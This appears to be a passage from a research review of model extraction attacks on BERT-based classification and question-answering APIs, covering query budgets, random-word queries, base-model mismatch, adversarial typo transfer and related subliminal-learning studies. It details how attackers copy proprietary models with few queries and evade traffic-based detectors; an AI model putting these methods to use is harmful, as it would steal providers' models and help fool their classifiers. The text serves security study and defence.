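| Trustpilot (22,142) | 85.5 | Reviews | 80.0 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| | | News | 79.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| AG News (112,000) | 94.5 | Reviews | 86.6 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 91.3 |
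| | | News | 89.1 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 92.3 |
| Blog (7,098) | 97.1 | Reviews | 36.8 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| | | News | 18.0 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 87.6 |

According to the paper, copies made with 1x and 5x queries reached 0.85 to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy, but one copy, made by querying the Trustpilot victim with reviews at 5x, was slightly more accurate than the victim.

For two of the victims, using queries close to the victim's subject improved the copy more than sending ten times as many queries. On Yelp, 52,000 Amazon reviews produced a better copy than 520,000 news articles, and on AG News, 11,200 news articles did better than 112,000 reviews. This fits the comparison with real examples, because the copy learns more from a query when its text resembles the victim's intended input.

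The blog classifier is the exception to the smooth curves. At 0.1x, its copies scored 18.0% with news and 36.8% with reviews on a task with ten topics. He and colleagues point out that this victim has by far the smallest training set, so its 0.1x is about 710 queries, while Yelp's is 52,000. The training schedule may also have contributed. They trained every model for four passes over the data in batches of 64, so a copy trained on 710 queries got fewer than 50 weight updates. An attacker can train for longer without paying the provider more. But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because at 0.5x it was the same for both kinds of text, and the copies scored 84.6% with reviews and 32.9% with news.

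More queries also made the copies more useful for finding inputs that fool the victim. He and colleagues added small typing errors to texts until the copy misclassified them, then sent the altered texts to the victim. On the blog task, the victim misclassified 64.9% of them when the copy was trained at 1x and 76.5% at 5x. The victim's error rate also rose on Yelp (35.5% to 43.3%) and AG News (47.5% to 53.6%), but not on Trustpilot, where the copy's accuracy had also barely changed.

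### A few hundred queries

The smallest 2019 budget for SST-2 was 6,735 queries. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) used 120 to 960 in its main experiments. The victims were classifiers trained on SST-2, AG News, IMDB film reviews and, for hate speech detection, posts from a white-supremacist forum. The services returned only hard labels, and both victim and copy used BERT-base. *MeaeQ* ran each attack ten times, so its results include a measure of spread, unlike those of the 2019 sweep.

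They compared their method with a baseline they call random sampling, which uses real Wikipedia sentences picked at random, a few of them with words swapped as in the 2019 Wikipedia queries. Their method also draws on Wikipedia but favours sentences related to the task and avoids ones that resemble one another. The table shows agreement with the victim and its standard deviation over the ten runs.

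| Victim | Queries | Randomly chosen sentences | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 ± 0.0 | 75.8 ± 4.5 |
| | 574 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 81.0 ± 2.6 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 ± 7.7 | 82.5 ± 3.6 |
| | 536 | 78.6 ± 8.0 | 86.5 ± 1.5 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 ± 3.8 | 65.3 ± 9.1 |
| | 320 | 63.2 ± 8.0 | 79.9 ± 2.0 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.9 ± 3.3 |
| | 960 | 82.3 ± 3.0 | 85.3 ± 1.8 |

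All ten copies in the hate-speech baseline had an accuracy of exactly 50.0%, which is what a copy would score by giving every post the same label, if the test set is evenly split. Wikipedia sentences are rarely hateful, and the authors report that the victim's answers to them were split as unevenly as 30 to 1. At that ratio, 191 queries contain about six examples of the rarer answer, and a copy can match nearly all its training data by ignoring them. Selecting relevant sentences brought in more examples of the rarer answer. The resulting gain in accuracy was smallest on AG News, which the authors attribute to the similarity between Wikipedia articles and news.

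The text's similarity to the task again mattered more than the number of queries. In a separate test on the IMDB victim, 120 fragments from SST-2, which are also about films, gave 70.8% agreement, while 800 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences gave 66.8%. With 320 of IMDB's own training reviews, agreement was 84.7%, compared with 79.9% for the same number of selected Wikipedia sentences.

Dai and colleagues also tried random-word queries and say in a footnote that they did not work well, without giving figures. This is plausible because in the 2019 sweep, random words were 13.7 points behind Wikipedia text on SST-2 at 6,735 queries. Hard labels probably made the results worse, since Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities help mainly when the queries look nothing like the task. In their image experiment, an attacker with 1% of the real images plus random noise reached 47.2% with probabilities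 and 26.4% with top answers only, though the benefit was smaller on MNLI. The footnote does not show how much of the failure came from having few queries and how much from hard labels, but it means that the 2019 success with random words should not be assumed to hold for a few hundred queries.

Even with 201 selected queries, copies of the SST-2 classifier averaged only 81.0% accuracy, against 92.6% for the victim. The paper also reports that copies reached 86 to 93% of their victims' accuracy at its smallest budgets, but those figures are the best of ten runs. For each copy, the authors kept the training checkpoint that scored best on a validation set. If that set came from the victim's data, as their description of the datasets suggests, an attacker with no real examples would do somewhat worse.

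The blog copies in He and colleagues' study collapsed at 710 queries, so the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) overstates the result when it lists their attack among those that remain effective with a limited number of queries. The survey says the same of Dai and colleagues' attack, which is fair. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) reports 60 to 95% of the target's accuracy from roughly 1,000 to 8,500 selected queries on several image and text models, including BERT, a range that covers both useful and poor copies.

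The number of queries also affects how likely a provider is to notice an attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) starts from the observation that each query may look plausible by itself and that evidence of an attack builds up only over a window of traffic. Two hundred related Wikipedia sentences give such a detector little evidence. Random-word queries are easier to notice because the attacker needs tens of thousands of them, and even a single one hardly looks plausible.

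### The saving from a matched base

Nearly all budget curves for text classifiers come from experiments in which the attacker started from the victim's own base model. They show how quickly a copy improves under that condition, and they allow fair comparisons between kinds of query because every kind has the same head start. They cannot show how many queries the matched base saved, because that would take a second curve for the same victim, made with a mismatched base. The saving at a given accuracy would be the difference in the number of queries between the two curves.

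Without the second curve, the first still gives some idea of how many extra queries might make up for a wrong guess of the base model. On SQuAD the Wikipedia copy gained 1.3 points between 1x and 2x, so an attacker whose mismatched base lost that much at 1x could perhaps make it up by doubling the number of queries. On MNLI, going from 1x to 10x added only 1.5 points, so an attacker who lost more than that at 1x could not make it up with ten times as many queries of the same kind.

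This assumes that the two curves have the same shape, which may be wrong. *StolenLoRA* (2025) studied image classifiers built by adding a small trained component to a public network, the backbone. When the attacker had the same backbone as the victim, replacing probabilities with hard labels cut one copy's accuracy from 75.35% to 67.00%. When the attacker had a different backbone, the effect was inconsistent, and hard labels sometimes gave the better copy.

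## Why nonsense text carries information about the task

The budget curves show how quickly a copy improves as it trains on more random-word queries, but not why it improves. One random-word query to the SQuAD service paired a jumbled paragraph with the question "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The service answered "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap". No reader could tell whether that answer is right. Yet a copy trained on 87,599 such queries and answers scored 79.1 F1 on real questions.

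### How arbitrary the answers are

Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victim models with different random seeds. Each scored between 90 and 90.5 F1 on real questions. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of these models, which shows how arbitrary their answers to nonsense questions are.

| Questions | Agreement between victims (F1) |
|---|---|
| SQuAD training questions | 96.9 |
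| SQuAD development questions | 90.4 |
| Wikipedia queries | 53.0 |
| Random-word queries | 41.2 |

The last two figures lie between the roughly 90 we would expect if the answers to nonsense followed entirely from what SQuAD teaches and the near-zero we would expect if they were pure accident. A paragraph of 100 words contains 490 spans of five words or fewer, so two models picking at random would rarely overlap. Some of each victim's behaviour on nonsense therefore comes from the task and is common to all five, and the rest depends on the seed. The seed-dependent answers act like labelling errors in the copy's training data. The copy can memorise them, but they won't help it with real questions.

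Agreement among the five victims varied widely around the average. In the same pool of queries, all five gave the same answer to some, while for others no two answers shared a word. The researchers sorted a pool ten times the size of SQuAD's training set by agreement, took subsets of various sizes from the top and the bottom, and trained a copy on each. High-agreement subsets consistently gave better copies than random subsets of the same size, and low-agreement subsets gave worse ones. The gap was widest for small subsets, which would make sense if they have fewer good examples to outweigh the arbitrary ones.

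Krishna and Papernot suggest that the queries on which victim models agree are closer to real questions. They explain that an attacker can't easily exploit this, because selecting queries by agreement requires several independently trained victims and paying for the whole pool before discarding most of it. One victim's confidence isn't a safe substitute for agreement, because a single model can be nearly certain about a meaningless input. The MNLI victim gave "contradiction" a probability of 99.98% for a pair whose premise begins "wicket eagle connecting beauty".

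### What people make of the same questions

High agreement among the victims could mean that the selected questions make some sense. As a test, three graduate students who did not know the purpose of the research answered each set of twenty questions, giving 60 answers per set.

| Questions | Answers that exactly matched the reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 77% | 85 |
| Wikipedia queries, all victims agree | 23% | 33 |
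| Random-word queries, all victims agree | 22% | 32 |

The reference answer is SQuAD's own for the real questions and the victims' unanimous answer for the others. The two kinds of nonsense differ by one answer out of 60 (14 against 13), which is not a meaningful difference. The gap between nonsense and real questions is large enough to be meaningful despite the small sample.

A match rate of 22% is poor for a reading test but far above what random spans would give. In interviews, the annotators said they looked for words that the question and the paragraph shared and then picked a name or similar phrase nearby. In one Wikipedia query, for example, the paragraph opens with "Due to the proximity of Ottoman forces", the question is "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" and the victim's answer is "Ottoman forces". The question and the paragraph share the word "proximity", which appears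 just before the answer.

The annotators also agreed with one another more often on questions where the victims agreed. On Wikipedia queries, the annotators' average pairwise F1 was 45.3 where the victims agreed and 25.5 where they didn't. On random-word queries, it was 29.9 and 11.7, compared with 93.3 on real questions. So people and models respond to some of the same cues, but people can't see most of what determines the victims' answers. A provider reading its logs can see that these nonsense queries are odd, but can't tell which of them would be most useful for training a copy.

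### Class balance and word overlap in MNLI

The experiments on how to construct queries show more directly where the information comes from, because only the text changes while the victim and base model stay the same. On MNLI with Wikipedia queries, unrelated sentences gave 52.0% and shuffled premises gave 56.1%, while replacing three words and keeping to common vocabulary gave 77.8%.

Both weak recipes train the copy on unbalanced labels, with almost no entailment in the first and mostly entailment in the second. Each label applies to about a third of real pairs, so a copy that never answers "entailment" can't exceed roughly 67% accuracy, even if it labels every other pair correctly.

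Krishna and colleagues note that this matches earlier work by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen on the shortcuts that natural language inference models learn. The victim's reliance on word overlap helps the attacker, who can control the mix of labels by adjusting the overlap.

Overlap alone can't explain the victim's labels, though. Pairs with three replaced words all have high overlap, yet the victim labels some "entailment", some "neutral" and some "contradiction". It gave "entailment" to a pair about a shock wave in which "Court," became "ceremony", and "contradiction" to the pair beginning "wicket eagle", in which "predecessor, Mobile" became "songs, home". The label must also depend on which words changed and what replaced them. A copy that learns these labels learns something about how the victim compares individual words, which also helps on real pairs.

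The number of replaced words mattered mainly for Wikipedia premises, where accuracy rose from 72.8% with one replaced word to 76.5% with four. Common vocabulary helped a little for both random and Wikipedia premises. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 76.3% when random premises used only the 10,000 most frequent words, and from 76.0% to 77.8% when the rare words in Wikipedia premises were replaced, which damages their grammar. These are single runs, and accuracy sometimes fell by up to 0.9 points as the query budget grew, so the vocabulary effect is probably real but small.

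Studies of images support the point about balance. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) trained students on a teacher's answers to unrelated images. When the answers favoured some classes, adding images that evened out the counts always improved the student, even if the added images were random noise. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) measured balance as the entropy of the teacher's label counts divided by its maximum, so a score of 1 means equal counts in every class. Their teacher sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy. Aircraft photographs scored 0.116 for balance and produced a student with 11.4% accuracy, barely above guessing, while abstract computer-generated patterns scored 0.939 and produced a student with 94.0% accuracy.

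Balancing the labels was not enough. Frank and Davis selected their noise images by the same procedure, which evens out the labels as far as the teacher's answers allow, but the student still reached only 69.2%, and 22.1% with 100 classes. They attribute part of the patterns' advantage to features such as lines, corners and texture, which random pixels lack. This may be why nonsense works better in text than in images, since each random word appeared many times in BERT's pretraining text. A closer counterpart in images would be a collage of pieces cut from real photographs, which Krishna and Papernot propose as an experiment.

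### Question words and word frequency in SQuAD

A SQuAD answer is a span of the paragraph, so there are no fixed classes to balance, and different signals are useful. The table shows how often each copy found the exact answer to real questions. The victim did so 83.9% of the time. In every row, the attacker built the questions from words in the paragraph, with or without an opening word such as "who" and a question mark.

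| How the paragraph was made | With question word and mark | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD paragraphs | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| Random words, drawn as often as they occur in Wikipedia | 70.9% | 56.8% |
| Random words, all equally likely | 63.4% | 43.2% |

When every word is equally likely, "the" and "of" appear no more often than rare words. Restoring natural frequencies brings back these small words, which mark phrases in ordinary English. This added 7.5 points when the questions had question words and 13.6 when they did not. Starting each question with a question word and ending it with a question mark added 7.5 points on Wikipedia paragraphs and 20.2 on the least natural paragraphs, probably because "who", "when" and "where" narrow the answer to a person, a date or a place. If the victim tends to pick a name after "who" even in a jumbled paragraph,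 training on its answers gives the copy the same tendency, which is also correct for real questions.

A much later experiment also found that frequencies alone can carry a signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how a language model with an implanted liking for some animal passes it on through lists of numbers. They replaced the numbers with independent random draws that kept only the frequencies of the original model's first numbers. Students trained on these draws still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect in one family of small models and 5 to 36% in another, so how much of the effect survives the loss of order varies greatly between models.

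### What the pretrained encoder contributes

One explanation for the attack's success is that the public encoder has already learned most of what the classifier needs. Pretraining puts passages with words like "intoxicating" and "overbearing" in different regions of the vector space, so a sentiment classifier needs little more than a direction in that space along which texts become more positive. Random strings also contain words with a favourable or unfavourable tone, so their vectors vary along the same direction, and the attacker can learn from the victim's labels which end is positive. If this is right, the text needn't mean anything, as long as its vectors are spread out enough to determine the direction.

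This would also explain why neutral text can teach sentiment. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), which adopted the recipes of the 2019 attack, used unmodified sentences for SST-2. Most of them express no sentiment, but the victim still has to give each one a sentiment score. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) found a similar effect with clothing images. Its copies recognised a class with high precision even after the experimenters removed every image that the victim rated more than 10% likely to belong to that class. The paper attributes this to small rises and falls in the probabilities. Probabilities aren't essential for copying BERT, however, since the Wikipedia copies did almost as well with hard labels.

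Two kinds of evidence suggest that the encoder is important. In the 2019 paper, a question-answering network without BERT-style pretraining did far worse than BERT on nonsense, although it learned well from real questions. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2020) compressed a 12-layer BERT-base classifier into smaller BERTs and included random words as a baseline. DBpedia is a topic task with 14 classes, while AG News has 4. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

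| Model | Training text | AG News | DBpedia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | Real | 94.2 | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Student, 6 layers | Real | 94.1 | 99.3 | 87.0 |
| Student, 6 layers | Random words | 85.4 | 93.9 | 77.1 |
| Student, 4 layers | Real | 93.8 | 99.3 | 85.9 |
| Student, 4 layers | Random words | 78.5 | 77.3 | 67.6 |

With real text, the four-layer student scored at most 1.1 points below the six-layer one, but with random words it scored 6.9 to 16.6 points below. The smaller student clearly has the capacity for these tasks, so what the student starts with must matter more when it trains on nonsense. The absolute scores may overstate what an attacker could achieve. In the algorithm that Ma and colleagues give for their own method, the student starts from the teacher's fine-tuned layers and also learns to match some of the teacher's internal vectors, but an API customer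 has access to neither the layers nor the vectors.

The encoder may supply more than word meaning. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) replaced every token in standard datasets with another according to a fixed table, which removed the tokens' usual meanings but preserved the patterns of order and repetition. This is nearly the reverse of a random-word query, which keeps word meanings but loses word order. Pretrained models still transferred useful knowledge to the altered tasks, which suggests that pretraining also teaches general skills such as matching a token in one place with the same token in another. Both the MNLI and the SQuAD recipes depend on this matching.

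The encoder can't be a complete explanation, because every MNLI copy in the ablations started from the same BERT-large, yet their accuracy ranged from 52.0% to 78.1%. A fixed encoder plus a direction also can't explain the five SQuAD victims, which started from identical public weights but gave different answers to most nonsense queries. Fine-tuning changed each of them in ways that hardly show on real questions.

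### Whether the copy inherits shortcuts

The other main explanation is that a victim model relies partly on simple cues, and nonsense text contains enough of those cues for the copy to learn them. The overlap pattern in MNLI, the question words in SQuAD and the annotators' strategy all support this. So does the plateau on MNLI, since the copy can't learn a rule from more queries of a kind that never triggers it.

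None of these studies scored the copies separately on real pairs where word overlap points to the wrong label, which would settle the question. If copying passes on mainly shortcuts, the copies should do much worse than the victim on those pairs and about as well elsewhere. Until someone measures this, the simplest reading is that both explanations hold: the encoder can already compare words and recognise types of phrase, and the victim's answers show which comparisons matter for the task. Defenders should expect nonsense queries to work best on tasks where a few local cues decide most cases. The random-word attack's failure on BoolQ fits this, but it could have other causes.

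A model's outputs can also transmit knowledge that involves neither language nor shortcuts. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained a GPT-2 classifier to memorise 6,000 strings of random numbers, each with a random label out of 1,000. A second GPT-2 learned from the classifier's probabilities on 80% of the strings and then labelled over 60% of the rest correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%. No rule connects the strings to their labels, so the probabilities must have carried information about the labels of the remaining strings. This mechanism probably matters little for SST-2, because a two-way sentiment classifier returns in effect one number per query, which reveals far less than 1,000 probabilities.

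### Shared starting weights

The attacker and victim in the 2019 experiments also started from the same weights. Recent work on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from outputs unrelated to those traits, suggests that this could itself help. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a small digit-recognition network extra outputs that had no task. After training the teacher to recognise digits, they trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student reached 75.2% accuracy on real digits when it started from the teacher's initial weights, and 9.5%, about chance, when it did not.

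Their explanation is clearest for one training step by each model. Let *z* be the student's scores on a real digit, ∇ℓ the gradient that the teacher followed when it learned that digit, and *M* a matrix that measures how far a weight change that alters the extra outputs on noise also alters *z*. The student's step then changes its scores by approximately

Δ*z* ≈ −*c* · *M* *M*ᵀ · ∇ℓ

where *c* is a positive constant. For any vector *v*, *v*ᵀ*M* *M*ᵀ*v* is the squared length of *M*ᵀ*v* and so can't be negative. The student's scores therefore never move against the direction in which the teacher learned. With different starting weights, the two matrices are no longer transposes of each other and the guarantee disappears.

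The result applies only loosely to a BERT service. The attacker's and victim's models start from the same encoder weights but different random heads, and fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. The theory also predicts that varied, meaningless inputs transfer more than structured ones, and Li and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Students trained on random numbers gave the teacher's favourite animal as their own in 90.8% of answers, compared with 63.1% for gibberish and 34.3% for medical questions. But in the extraction experiments, Wikipedia text beat random words on all three tasks where both worked. Shared weights may contribute there, but they can't be the main reason the copies succeed.

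Tang and colleagues found slight transfer even between models with different initial weights and training orders. Among students that beat every control, the median gain in preference was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a model to count letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting, while one with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

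Students trained from scratch can still learn from a teacher's outputs on distorted text when those outputs concern the task itself. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to match a larger one and slightly scrambled the input early in training. This lowered the students' prediction error more than ordinary distillation did. The same noise without a teacher produced about a seventh of the gain. Heavy noise made the teacher's own predictions much worse, and students trained with it did worse than those trained on clean text. This suggests a testable prediction for BERT services. If the copies learn mostly from the victim's outputs and a good encoder, an attacker with a different but equally strong base model should lose only a little accuracy.

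## What happens when the attacker's base model differs from the victim's

In the main 2019 experiment, the attacker's pretrained model was strong, as strong as the victim's, and identical to it down to the starting weights. Because the attacker had all three advantages at once, the experiment cannot show how much a mismatched base would weaken the attack. Anyone can download a strong model, so a provider might be able to remove only the third advantage, by not disclosing which model it used.

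### An attacker with no pretrained model

To measure how much it helps to have any pretrained model, Krishna and colleagues used QANet, a question-answering network that they trained on SQuAD from random weights. QANet has 1.3 million parameters, compared with BERT-large's 340 million. They trained one version with GloVe and one without. GloVe is a public set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. The table gives F1 on SQuAD's real development questions.

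| Training material | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human answers | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Real questions, victim's answers | – | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia queries, victim's answers | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random-word queries, victim's answers | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

QANet with GloVe scored 11 points below BERT-large when both were trained on real questions, 27 points below with Wikipedia queries and 23 points below with random-word queries. It learned as well from the victim's answers as from human ones, so the answers don't explain the wider gaps. QANet probably fell further behind because, unlike the pretrained BERT-large, it had to learn how English works from the training questions, and it couldn't do that from nonsense ones.

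Word vectors alone provided part of the benefit. On random-word queries, adding GloVe to QANet gained 12.7 points, and replacing QANet with BERT-large gained another 23.2. The second gain can't be credited to pretraining alone, because BERT-large is also far bigger than QANet and has a different design. A stricter test would train BERT-large's architecture from random weights, which the paper does not do. Still, pretraining is the most plausible cause because the gap between the two models widened so much on random-word queries.

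### Large and small versions of BERT

Krishna and colleagues also tried every pairing of BERT-large and BERT-base, using Wikipedia queries at 1x.

| Victim's base | Attacker's base | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

BERT-large was the better starting model for the attacker against both victims, including the one built on BERT-base. "Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs" concludes that attackers can maximise accuracy by fine-tuning a more powerful model, and that "matching architectures is a secondary concern".

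In the table, the size of the attacker's model mattered slightly more than whether it matched the victim's. Averaged over the two victims, moving the attacker from BERT-base to BERT-large added about 3 points on each task. Matched pairs beat mismatched ones by an average of a little over 2 points on MNLI and a little under 2 on SQuAD. Against the BERT-base victim on MNLI, the larger attacker scored only 0.6 points higher, which could easily be chance in single runs.

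Even those 2 points may have nothing to do with sharing the victim's weights. The worst result in the grid came from a small copy of a large victim, and the copy's size may be the reason. Karmakar and Basu found a similar asymmetry between much simpler models. A logistic regression lost accuracy when it copied a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, but a convolutional network copied a logistic regression slightly better than another logistic regression did. The BERT-base victims were also probably less accurate than the BERT-large ones, which would lower their copies' scores. Together these two effects could produce the whole pattern, but readers can't check this because Krishna and colleagues don't report the BERT-base victims' own accuracy.

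The worst pairing, a BERT-base attacker against a BERT-large victim, may have needed three to four times as many queries as a BERT-large attacker to reach the same score. BERT-base reached 72.5% on MNLI after 392,702 queries. A BERT-large attacker scored 71.6% with 0.2x that budget and 75.9% with 0.5x, so it probably would have reached 72.5% at roughly a quarter of the budget, or 100,000 queries. By the same estimate, it would have matched BERT-base's 81.2 F1 on SQuAD at about 0.3x, or 25,000 queries.

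This is only a rough reading, because some of the loss comes from BERT-base being the weaker model, not from the mismatch, and Krishna and colleagues did not test a mismatched base with different numbers of queries. Extra queries might not close the gap, which was 5.3 points on MNLI, far more than the matched copy gained from ten times as many queries.

### A stronger base from another family

Krishna and colleagues also tested an attacker with a better base model than BERT-large, the best model in the BERT grid. They used XLNet-large, a 2019 language model that outperforms BERT-large on many tasks, to copy their BERT-large SQuAD service. The table gives F1 scores.

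| Training material | BERT-large | XLNet-large | XLNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human answers | 90.6 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia queries, victim's answers | 86.1 | 89.2 | 3.1 |
| Random-word queries, victim's answers | 79.1 | 80.9 | 1.8 |

The first row shows how much better XLNet-large is at the task. If starting from the victim's pretrained weights helped much, this lead should have shrunk or disappeared when both models trained on BERT-large's answers. It grew by 0.9 points with Wikipedia queries and shrank by 0.4 with random words, and changes of that size could be chance. This is better evidence than the size grid that a strong base matters more than a matched one. But it covers only one task, and the paper didn't test an XLNet victim, so we don't know what a matched XLNet pair would score. The paper also reports only accuracy, not agreement, for its mismatched copies.

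*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (2022) varies the victim's base model and always starts the attacker from BERT-base. The six victims start from different sizes of BERT, RoBERTa (a later model with BERT's design and a better training recipe) and XLNet. Whether a matching base helps the attacker depends on how one measures success. The copy with the matching base had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 85.15%. But its victim was also the weakest, at 85.53%, so this copy came within 0.4 points of its victim, while the others fell short by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

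More accurate victims did not reliably produce more accurate copies. The XLNet-large victim was the most accurate, at 87.21%, but the best copy, at 86.13%, came from the XLNet-base victim. The paper suggests that the attacker's queries differed too much from the victims' training data for the copies to benefit from the better victims. All six copies scored within a point of one another, so the victim's base model hardly mattered for an attacker who only wants a working classifier.

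### A multilingual copy of an English service

An attacker may also deliberately choose a different base to get a copy that can do things the victim can't. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020) copied an English natural language inference service with XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on text in over 100 languages. The victim, a RoBERTa-large model that scored 90.6% on MNLI, returned only hard labels, and the attacker sent about 392,000 random-word queries.

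| Attacker's base | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (matched) | 84.3% |
| XLM-R-large | 78.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.8% |
| XLM-R-base | 69.0% |

The paper says that the multilingual base does not "appreciably reduce" the attack's performance, which is generous, since performance fell 5.7 points at the large size. Replacing RoBERTa-base with XLM-R-base lowered performance by 5.8 points, even though RoBERTa-base isn't the victim's base. The loss at the large size therefore probably reflects a weaker base for English rather than a mismatch with the victim's weights. However, the experiment can't rule out that RoBERTa's two sizes share traits that XLM-R lacks.

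XLM-R is not much weaker on real English examples. XLM-R-large reached 89.1% after training on all of MNLI, though on a different test set. As with QANet, the gap was much larger on nonsense text.

The attacker's copy worked in 14 other languages, although the queries were all ungrammatical strings of English words. Its accuracy was 77.0% on the English test set, 71.8% in Spanish, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.3% in Urdu. XLM-R-large trained on real English pairs was much more accurate in all of them, with 73.8% in Urdu. When Keskar and colleagues trained the copy further on 5% of MNLI's real pairs, its English accuracy rose to 86.2%, but they did not report XLM-R's accuracy after training on that 5% alone.

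The choice of query words affected the copy's accuracy more than the choice of base model did. When the random words came from research papers on COVID-19 instead of Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 78.6% to the level of guessing.

### Accuracy survives a mismatch better than agreement does

The results above concern a competitor who wants a working product. He et al. also measured how a mismatch affects an attacker who wants to fool the victim. They repeated their typing-error attack, which puts typos in the words that most influence the copy, on AG News classifiers built on different base models. Each copy was a BERT-base model trained on its victim's answers to 112,000 news texts.

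| Victim's base | Copy's accuracy | Altered texts that fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (matched) | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | 89.7% | 32.7% |

The copies' accuracy differs by at most 1.2 points, or about 18 of the 1,457 test articles. The share of altered texts that fooled the victim differs by almost 20 points and is highest for the matched pair. He and colleagues also tried three standard attacks that did not use the copy's internal workings. With a matched copy, these fooled the BERT-base victim between 16.1% and 25.6% of the time. Against RoBERTa-large, the attacks that did use the copy's internal workings lost most of their advantage.

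Some of that drop may come from the victims, since RoBERTa-large might cope better with typing errors. He and colleagues did not test this by attacking it through a RoBERTa copy. Their other comparison avoids the problem by changing only the attacker's model. Altered texts fooled the BERT-base victim 47.5% of the time when they came from a BERT-base copy and 37.2% when they came from a BERT-large copy, even though the BERT-large copy was slightly more accurate. With a BERT-large victim, texts from a BERT-large copy fooled it 59.3% of the time and texts from a BERT-base copy 42.7%.

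Averaged over the four pairings, matching the victim's base model added about 13 points to the success rate of the altered texts, and using the larger base added about 3. Both effects on AG News accuracy were under a point. So the conclusion that matching is secondary holds for accuracy but not for attacks that use the copy to find the victim's weaknesses.

It helps to write both measures as sums of two parts:

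accuracy of the copy = share both get right + share only the copy gets right

agreement = share both get right + share both get wrong with the same answer

Changing the attacker's base model can reduce a copy's agreement with the victim without changing its accuracy, because avoiding one of the victim's mistakes raises accuracy but lowers agreement. Suppose a two-way classifier gets 930 of 1,000 reviews right. One copy repeats 50 of its 70 mistakes and adds 40 new ones, so it gets 910 right and agrees with the victim on 940. Another copy, built on a different base model, repeats only 30 of the victim's mistakes and adds 60 new ones. It also gets 910 right but agrees with the victim on only 900.

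Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked three image classifiers with 180 combinations of copy design, queries and budget for each. The copies reproduced the victims' correct answers significantly better than their mistakes, so the victim's accuracy limited how closely a copy could agree with it. Any good model can learn the correct answers from the task, but mistakes depend more on the particular model, including the base it was built from.

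Oliynyk and colleagues worked with images and did not compare matched and mismatched public bases as the BERT studies do, so applying their finding to base models is an inference. The same inference would explain the typing-error results. An altered text fools both models only when they share a weakness, and two models that start from the same encoder probably share more weaknesses. In *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!*, an attack that uses the copy to infer private attributes from the victim's training data also weakened when the bases differed, though only slightly. On the paper's scale, where lower scores mean a more successful attack, the matched copy scored 35.97 and the mismatched copies scored 36.65 to 38.09.

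### Small budgets make the base matter more

The copies in He and colleagues' mismatch tests were each trained on over 100,000 queries. Dai and colleagues copied hate-speech classifiers with about 960 queries, testing every pairing of BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base as victim and attacker. With older query methods, such as picking Wikipedia sentences at random, the copy agreed well with the victim only when both used the same base model. Agreement was also high across different base models when the queries were sentences selected for relevance to hate speech.

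With the selected sentences, BERT copies in this study agreed with their victims more often than RoBERTa copies did, but the RoBERTa copies were more accurate.

In one test by Dai and colleagues, the attacker could not have matched the victim's base model, because the victim was ChatGPT, instructed to label posts as hateful or not. This classifier had 83.3% accuracy, and they copied it with about 1,530 queries. When the queries were selected sentences, a RoBERTa-large copy reached 79.5% accuracy and 85.4% agreement with ChatGPT. With random Wikipedia sentences, it reached only 64.4% and 59.8%. These are the best of ten runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. The smallest version of GPT-2, an older text-generating model, beat one three times its size by about 4 points on both measures, so a larger base model did not always give a better copy.

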